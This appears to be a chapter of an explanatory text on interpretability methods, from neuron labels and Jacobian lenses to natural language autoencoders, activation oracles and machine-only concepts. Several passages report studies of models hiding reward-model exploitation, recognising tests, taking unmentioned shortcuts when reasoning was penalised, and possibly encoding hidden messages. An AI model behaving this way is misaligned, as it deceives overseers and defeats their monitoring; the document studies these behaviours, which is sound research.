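Detection and simulation both treat a label as good if it predicts when a unit fires. As an argument that the label is correct, this needs several premises:

1. The label predicts when the unit fires on the test texts.
2. The test texts represent the texts that matter.
3. The property that predicts firing is the one the unit responds to.
4. What makes the unit fire also tells us what it does in the model.

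How well a label seems to predict a feature's activity depends on the test passages. Autoencoder features are active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so someone who always predicted "inactive" would be right more than 99.99% of the time on ordinary text. A test therefore needs plenty of active examples, and inactive ones that are easy to mistake for active ones. For example, Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Colorado. If the inactive examples were random text, the label "western American states" might do almost as well as "Colorado". The test would need passages about Utah to distinguish the two labels.

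The choice of texts matters because the same neuron also occasionally responds to text about tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would miss this but still score well on most samples. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million pieces of text through one model, and on average 15% of the features in their largest autoencoder never fired, so a label for one of those features would have no evidence behind it. Missing rare cases may hardly matter to someone who wants a rough map of the network, but an engineer looking for a dangerous behaviour may care about them most.

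A label can also name something that only occurs alongside the real cause. Leike, Wu and colleagues, in OpenAI's summary of the 2023 project, warn that a high-scoring label may fail on unusual texts because it only describes a correlation. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which people interpreted the same directions in a language model very differently depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Cammarata describes a "Titanic" neuron whose apparently unrelated firings often turned out to predict that "boat" would come next, but the software had looked only at the preceding text.

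A label that predicts when a neuron fires may not describe the neuron's effect. Suppose the rival lender's network had a third intermediate neuron that copied years at address but had an outgoing weight of zero. "Years at address" would predict its value perfectly, yet the neuron would never affect a decision. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input, and its detection score was only 0.6. They propose a separate test in which researchers activate a feature and measure whether the label fits the text the model then writes.

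The 73% result from Tigges and colleagues partly answers this objection, because it shows that the descriptions capture many of the firings the model depends on. But a simulated neuron still acts through the network's original outgoing connections. It can reproduce the neuron's effect even if the description doesn't mention that effect, so an engineer who wants to change what the model writes would still have to find out what that effect is.

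## Translating internal activity into sentences

A label such as "Colorado" can describe what one neuron responds to. But the activation at one layer of a language model usually holds information about many things and how they relate, and a set of labels leaves out the relations. Researchers have therefore tried to translate whole activations into language, first as single words and then as sentences.

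### Reading out single words

A language model multiplies the activation from its last layer by a fixed matrix to score every piece of text in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. The pieces of text with the highest scores are the translation.

The logit lens works only if the earlier layer stores information in the same way as the last one. Suppose a language model decides on loans, and in its last layer the first number counts towards "approve" and the second towards "refuse". If a middle layer stores them in the opposite order, an activation of (3, 1) there favours "refuse", but the logit lens gives "approve".

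In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced research that corrects for this. The paper behind it, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls the new method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation h changes the final activation, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They average the results over a thousand prompts:

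J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J is a matrix that converts the layer's activations into the form the last layer uses. In the lending example, it would swap the two numbers. The usual final step then gives a score for each word:

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here W is the model's fixed matrix and norm is a standard rescaling. Averaging over prompts helps separate what an activation generally makes the model write from how the model uses it in a particular text.

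When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the counting. While the model counted, the J-lens listed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In some safety tests it listed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the components for these words from the activations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it hadn't before. This result is better evidence than the word list alone because it shows that the components affected the model's behaviour.

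The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the basic method covers only words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to longer words and phrases by scoring a list of candidates. But even a perfect list doesn't show how its words relate to each other. If "fake" is on it, a reader can't tell whether the model is treating the whole scenario as fake or only a document in it.

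### Asking a second model

Researchers translate activations into sentences with a verbalizer, a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo, et al., 2026) explains two early methods. One of them, Patchscopes, needs no training. A researcher runs the target model on a text and saves one activation. The researcher then gives a second copy of the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of its activations with the saved one. The text the second copy writes next is the translation.

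LatentQA trains the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. The researchers know the answers because they gave the target model an instruction, for example to bring up quantum mechanics in its next reply. An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained in much the same way on a wider mix of tasks, with about a million examples. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how an oracle takes in an activation h from the target model. At a placeholder in the oracle's prompt, its own activation r becomes

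r + s × ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r and s is a strength, normally 1. The target model supplies only a direction, which the software rescales to suit the oracle. If r is (0, 2) and h is (30, 40), the direction of h is (0.6, 0.8), and the oracle continues with (1.2, 3.6).

An oracle can answer precise questions, but researchers can train it only on examples where they already know the answer. The question can also prompt the oracle to guess. In one Anthropic test, researchers asked an oracle why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle invented a theory about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of the questions also changed the oracles' scores by about 10%.

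### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that needs no questions and no known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it turns an activation into a code and back again, but the code is a passage of English.

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. At one placeholder in a fixed prompt, the researchers insert the activation in place of the usual word embedding, and the verbalizer writes four or five short descriptions of it. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the descriptions, and a simple learned formula converts its last activation into ĥ, an estimate of the original activation h. Training tries to minimise

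loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The software first rescales every activation to a length of 1. Suppose h is (1, 0) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. If the average activation were (0, 0), always guessing it would give an error of 1, so the FVE would be 0.6.

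This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or related to the activation's content. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

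The next stage uses reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass back through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes a description, the reconstructor turns it into an activation, and the reward is −‖h − ĥ‖². Training makes descriptions with high rewards more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of the summaries. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions. On three Claude models, this stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

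A fifth to two fifths of the variation is therefore lost in translation into English and back, and each autoencoder reads only one layer. The warm start may also have a lasting influence. Its summaries are one model's guesses about what another model would be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. After training, the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to translate every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

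### From a description to a cause

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

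This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is their most convincing case because anyone could inspect the faulty data without relying on the autoencoder's output.

The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ. They then replaced the activation h with

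h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the edit produced the intended rhyme roughly half the time. Some of the other endings were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The rhyme experiment may show only that adding something mouse-like to an activation makes the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment is a better test. Its instructions rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit hadn't added the word "odd". However, small changes to the prompt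 altered the results, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the model's behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that these edits show a causal connection but doubts that they reveal a belief about rewards. The activation might hold the model's belief, a copy of its instructions or a tendency towards a particular output, and the edit would have the same effect in all three cases. This objection seems right, because the edits show that the description leads to a state that affects the answer, but calling that state a "belief" needs further evidence.

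### Hidden codes and invented details

Since the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code, in which the descriptions read like ordinary English but the order of the sentences or the choice of synonyms carries the real information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the descriptions' parts, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they shortened the descriptions or removed contradictions, but those changes also remove ordinary information. So far there is little sign of a code, although the researchers think one would probably emerge with enough training.

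A more immediate problem is confabulation, where a description includes a fluent claim that nothing in the model or its input supports. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description gave the correct subject but wrongly claimed that the passage named a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. This error was typical, since claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for their themes and checking important findings by other methods.

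The rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat throughout training. Longer training might have been expected to reduce it, because when the researchers deleted single claims, losing a true one damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one.

In a later study, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models. Unsupported claims became more common in all three as reconstruction improved. They also examined descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

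These percentages may exaggerate the problem. A language model graded each claim by comparing it only with the input text, so a correct claim about what the model being described was about to write could count as unsupported. Despite their errors, the descriptions were informative enough that a separate model, given only the description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

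*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a reason why a description can mix useful and false claims, identifying the right activation without being faithful to what that activation does. Suppose a description contains two claims, that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second could be false or missing, and the reconstruction might be just as good. The reward depends on how close the reconstructed activation is to the original, so a false claim lowers the reward only if its wording moves the reconstruction further away.

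This matters most for claims that nobody can check against the input. According to Anthropic, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The figure fell, or at least didn't rise, when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. But a state that tracked artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would have changed the same way. The numbers are good evidence that the model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it has the thought "I am being tested".

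### Does the verbalizer need the activations?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it read the answer from the target model. Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers convey what they call privileged information, which people can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

They began with six sets of questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. Their baseline was an ordinary copy of the same language model, which saw the target's input text and the question but no activations. If the questions required privileged information, the baseline should have done worse than the verbalizers. Instead it matched or beat them on average:

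| What answered the question | Accuracy, Llama 3 | Accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with only the input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The verbalizers may still have used the activations, but these questions can't show that they did. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. On questions about currencies, this method was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the LatentQA verbalizer. So a verbalizer could do well just by recovering the text and answering as any other language model would.

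In a stricter test, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about imaginary people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the LatentQA verbalizer gave the right country for 72% of the people. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, which suggests that it had been guessing from the names. When they invented both the people and the answers, neither method answered any question correctly, although the target model had learned the facts.

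They then taught the invented facts to the verbalizers instead of the target model. The verbalizers gave answers that matched these facts between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the matches were probably lucky guesses. But the target model had never encountered the facts, so the verbalizers can't have read them from its activations.

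Li and colleagues did not test autoencoders. Training pushes a natural language autoencoder more strongly to use the activation, since a description that ignores it leads to a poor reconstruction. But much of the information in an activation is about the input text, so an autoencoder can score well by describing the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their main tests. The objection therefore applies to those scores, but not to the rhyme edit, which changed what the target model itself wrote.

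Anthropic's auditing experiment is harder to judge. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on made-up documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents that couldn't search the training data tried to find this hidden motive. An agent that used an autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents with other tools but no autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%.

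However, the researchers had built the verbalizer from the misaligned model, so it had learned from the same documents. When a description mentioned reward-model bias, the idea could have come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation. The source matters a lot to an auditor who wants to know what influenced a particular reply, and little to one who only wants to know what the model has learned.

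In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to keep a word secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from the secretive version's and gave the difference to an autoencoder. Its descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

Torrielli and colleagues tested activation oracles on a similar task. The target model read a prompt such as "Hint me", which didn't contain the secret word, and the oracle had to name the word. With 20 possible words, an oracle without activations could be right at most 5% of the time. Four oracles were right between 22% and 43% of the time.

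So verbalizers can convey some privileged information. The results may differ from those with the imaginary people because the secret words were ordinary ones, such as "blue", that the oracles had already learned. The verbalizers had never learned the names of the invented foods and countries, so they were unlikely to produce them.

### Doubt, reconstruction and a different reward

An oracle's sentences sound equally certain whether they are right or wrong, so Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to measure its confidence. In one, they asked the oracle to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In another, they asked the same question twenty times, with some randomness, and used the share of answers that agreed. In a third, called forced choice, they gave the oracle the 20 possible words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

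The last three columns of the table give the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Oracle for | Right, free answer | Right, forced choice | Stated number | Agreement | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
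| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle's stated confidence was useless because it was almost always 100%. Agreement was a much better indicator of whether an answer was correct. In one pair of answers about a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both, but agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

Forced choice also improved the answers. In free text, the oracles often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", even when they gave the right word the highest probability of the 20 candidates. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of candidates. The auditor can at least use agreement, which doesn't require a list, to help decide which answers to check first.

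*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the verbalizer's work into two stages. One model reconstructs the input text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction. A person can read the reconstruction to check whether it supports an answer.

They tested this on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. Three verbalizers, which answer questions directly, invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, while the two-stage method did so in 10%. All four rarely recovered the right name (3% for the two-stage method, 1% to 9% for the others). The two-stage method was right about the patient's sex 70% of the time, no better than a model that saw neither the note nor the activation, while the other verbalizers were almost always right. An omission is usually safer than an invented name, but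 here the reader also loses correct information. The method is also trained to recover the input, so it doesn't address the question of privileged information.

Lek and colleagues instead changed the reward for autoencoders. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out two directions. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the description doesn't help a reconstructor that has to give one best estimate, and the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

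In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added and tries to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the original as "right", so it earns a reward. On three open models, this method kept most of the gains in usefulness. The share of claims with no support in the text fell from 84% to 72% on one model, from 78% to 61% on another and from 81% to 73% on the third, so most claims were still unsupported.

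In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors in production. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### A model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A verbalizer may still be useful for these models, because the written reasoning could describe some steps accurately and leave out others. Unlike a verbalizer's description, this reasoning becomes input to the model as it continues, so it can influence the answer.

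*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reviews experiments in which researchers cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The model often gave the same answer. In other experiments, a hint in the prompt changed the answer, but the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. The paper compares this with a psychology experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, and many people then gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

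Training can also widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning, since the penalty can hide shortcuts without stopping them.

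## Concepts for which people have no word

Concept bottlenecks, neuron labels and verbalizers all translate into existing words. The label "Colorado" works because English has a name for what that neuron mostly responds to. If a model sorts its inputs by something nobody has named, these methods can only give the nearest word, and the reader may not notice that it doesn't quite fit.

### The argument for new words

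Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should coin words for such concepts. Their first premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some concepts belong to only one side, and even those that look shared tend to differ on close inspection. One of their examples is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players, and people still don't understand the general idea behind it.

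They then argue that understanding a model and controlling it are both communication problems. Someone who wants to know what a model counts as a good answer needs a way to refer to the model's notion of "good", and someone who wants safe answers has to convey the human notion of "safe" to the model.

The next premise is that existing words describe a model's concepts badly, because they carry their human meanings. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new label, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Such a label might have helped with the horse classifier, where the word "horse" obscured the classifier's reliance on a copyright tag.

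A long description avoids this problem but is awkward to use. Hewitt and colleagues compare it to describing a house every time instead of saying "house". A word also combines with others, as in "houseboat", and it leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations. They don't think a complete map of a network's circuits could replace such words, since biologists have mapped all the neural connections of a small worm but still can't explain the worm.

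The argument gives good reason to think new words would be useful, but weaker reason to think people can't understand AI without them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, even if it is long. People with no word for "house" would take longer to talk about houses, but they would still know what a house was. A new word doesn't guarantee understanding either. Hewitt and colleagues say it has to name something just outside what people already know, so that they can learn it.

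### Training a word into a model

In neologism learning, researchers add a token such as "~short" to a language model's vocabulary and initially give it the embedding of a neutral word. They then write prompts that end with "Give me a ~short answer" and pair each one with a chosen reply that has the property they want and a rejected reply that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding, so the model behaves as before when nobody uses the new word.

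The version that works best minimises

loss = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

where c is how much the log-probability of the chosen reply has risen since training began, r is the same for the rejected reply, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. At the start c and r are both 0, so the loss is 1.39. With β at 0.2, it drops to 0.44 if c rises to 5 and r falls to −5. The second term is there because training could otherwise widen the gap by making both replies less likely.

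Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried the idea on Gemma, an open model from Google. In one experiment, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 and found it only about 20% of the time, even with 100 tries. A new word trained on varied answers made its guesses much more diverse.

That word taught the model a human concept, but another was meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. Gemma wrote several replies to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. When they asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, using the new word in place of "good", the reply was effusive. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, Gemma refused to give a recipe. Gemma's own scores averaged 3.8 out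 of 5 for the first kind of reply and 3.2 for the second. The word did reveal that Gemma scores effusive answers higher than refusals, but that is easy to say in ordinary English.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether the model could explain its new words. They trained words for seven properties into a small Gemma model, asked it what each one meant, and had a stronger model condense the answers into a paraphrase. They also asked for synonyms. Then they replaced the new word in the prompt with the paraphrase or a synonym. The table shows what share of the gap between Gemma's usual replies and the training replies each paraphrase or synonym closed.

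| Property of the replies | New word | Long paraphrase | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuse of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words beat the paraphrases on average only because of one row, "like". Without it, the paraphrases average 92% and the new words 90%. English can easily describe the property in that row ("use the word 'like' all the time"), but the procedure didn't find that description.

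*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports similar results with another model. For short answers, a new word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, closing 86% to the new word's 69%. Using both new words together reduced that 69% to 23%. This counts against the claim that new words combine like ordinary ones, although Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations in their follow-up.

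In the follow-up, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 43 sentences to 16 on average. The same request also shortened replies from a Gemini model that had never been trained on the new word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models in a way people wouldn't expect.

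The best evidence for new words comes from a property the researchers call "likely". A reply is likely if Gemini assigns it a higher probability than a reference reply. Gemma produced likely replies 28% of the time when given five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time when given a new word. Many of the replies were also short, which may have helped them qualify. When the researchers asked for replies that were both likely and full of numbers, few were short, and only 24% were likely.

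### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

None of these experiments tested whether people could learn a concept that only a machine had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using a chess program that learned by playing against itself.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took the line it preferred and a worse line that it had considered, and recorded the activations at each step. They then looked for a direction v with

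v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and z⁻ the one in the worse line. They favoured directions with few non-zero entries, so that each would stand for one idea. The positions came from games where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Next, they tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and then tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

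They also tested each direction for novelty by trying to rebuild it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing this test is evidence that a concept is unusual in human play, but it can't prove that no human ever thought of it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of the remaining concepts. They solved puzzles, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

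| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, but the usual calculation from those counts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The evidence is therefore weaker than it looks, though the gain still probably isn't just luck.

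It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. They checked for a similar effect in the AI student by training it on random AlphaZero positions, which helped it less. They did not run such a comparison with the grandmasters, though it would have been the most useful addition to the study.

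The researchers also had trouble describing the concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, retreats, and later gives up its queen for a long-term advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, it prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice next to its own king. The researchers admit it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

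### A shape without a name

Suppose the imaginary lender buys a network that takes a graph of each applicant's bank balance over the past year as input and rejects anyone whose graph has a certain shape. Nobody can describe the shape briefly, but loan officers who study 200 sorted graphs can recognise it in new ones. They start calling such graphs "dorvy". Have they translated the network's concept?

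People often teach words this way, so it would be odd to deny it altogether. As *Foundations of Interpretable Models* points out, someone can convey "red" by pointing to red things. The officers would also pass the test in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), which is to predict how the machine's concept applies to new examples. The computer scientist Donald Michie set a similar standard in 1988. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he called machine learning "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned, which is tested by whether they can use what they were taught.

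So the network's concept has a translation, at least for the officers. But they still can't give an explanation in the 2017 sense, because they can't list the features of a graph that led to a refusal. A refused applicant who hears that their graph is "dorvy" learns nothing without seeing the examples. The officers might also have learned the wrong concept. If most of the dorvy graphs they studied dipped in December, they might be looking for the dip, and they would only find out when they saw graphs without it.

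A long paraphrase would be more useful to the applicant. Someone might eventually write a two-page description of dips and recoveries that picks out the same graphs, and the applicant could then check and dispute each condition. But a paraphrase may leave something out. Networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, although the difference has no familiar visual description. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites accuracies of 0.93 and 0.97 for these networks, where guessing would score 0.5. A formula based on known features, such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, reached about 0.78 in young adults. The networks and the formula were tested on different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but the list of features probably misses some of what the networks use.

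In the worst case, no one learns to recognise the shape, however many graphs they see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise to new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. The conjecture is hard to refute, because any failure to learn might be due to poor teaching. The five chess concepts on which grandmasters didn't improve are weak evidence against it, since each was tested with only about four puzzles and the players had limited time.

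A description alone doesn't rule out this outcome. "Gemini gives this reply a higher probability than the reference" is short and exact, but someone who fully understood it would still struggle to read two replies and tell which one Gemini gives the higher probability.

### Are most of the concepts human anyway?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so perhaps most of their concepts are human ones and the shortage of words is a minor problem. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports this view. More surprisingly, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from the activations of AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. This suggests that some concepts are useful enough for people and machines to arrive at them separately.

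But even when researchers can predict a human concept from activations, the model may not use exactly that concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared letters of the alphabet with the closest features in 36 sparse autoencoders. Only 5% of the features matched their letter. Most often, the feature covered nearly everything it should but was 2.7 times too broad, and meant something like "this letter near the start". Standard tests on new examples didn't reveal the difference.

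Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also argue that larger models won't close the gap by themselves. They expect it to widen as machines surpass people, because people can't yet have concepts for things they don't know how to do. That seems plausible for chess, but a machine could surpass people at some other skills by applying familiar concepts faster or more consistently.

Overall, the evidence suggests that many model concepts have a close human equivalent, but that the match is often inexact.

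### Grandmasters and everyone else

The chess study is some evidence that top experts can learn from a machine without a shared vocabulary. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected AlphaZero's ideas to be just within their reach, and they suggest that other players might need a different kind of teaching. For example, a club player might not understand why a queen sacrifice worked even after seeing the whole line.

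Novices can also learn without words. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* describes how people without medical training learned to locate abnormalities in medical images, and notes that people can learn a visual category without being able to state its rule. The lender's officers might learn to spot dorvy graphs without any special talent. But radiologists already know what the abnormalities are, so they can choose good examples and correct learners' mistakes. When only the machine has the concept, it has to supply the examples and corrections itself.

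Written explanations from a model may not be enough for ordinary learners either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) had people work on electrical circuits to learn a strategy for choosing informative examples. Some worked alone, some got explanations from a language model, and some got short ones from experts. It concluded that the model's explanations weren't yet good enough to teach the strategy. The chess study didn't test whether a grandmaster who had learned one of AlphaZero's concepts could teach it to a weaker player.

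## Interpretable to whom: experts and lay readers

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero because they already knew so much chess. What people learn from a translation of any model also depends on what they already know. A developer knows how the model works, a domain expert knows the model's subject, and a lay reader knows neither.

The people who understand a model and the people who understand its subject may be different. The imaginary lender's developer knows that each missed payment takes 1.5 points off the score, but may never have met a borrower. A loan officer with thirty years' experience knows that people miss payments after losing a job, or because a bank mislaid a standing order. But the officer may never have heard of a logistic function, and is then as much a lay reader as the applicant when it comes to how the model reached its score. Similarly, a radiologist who reads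 X-rays expertly may be a lay reader of the network that marks them.

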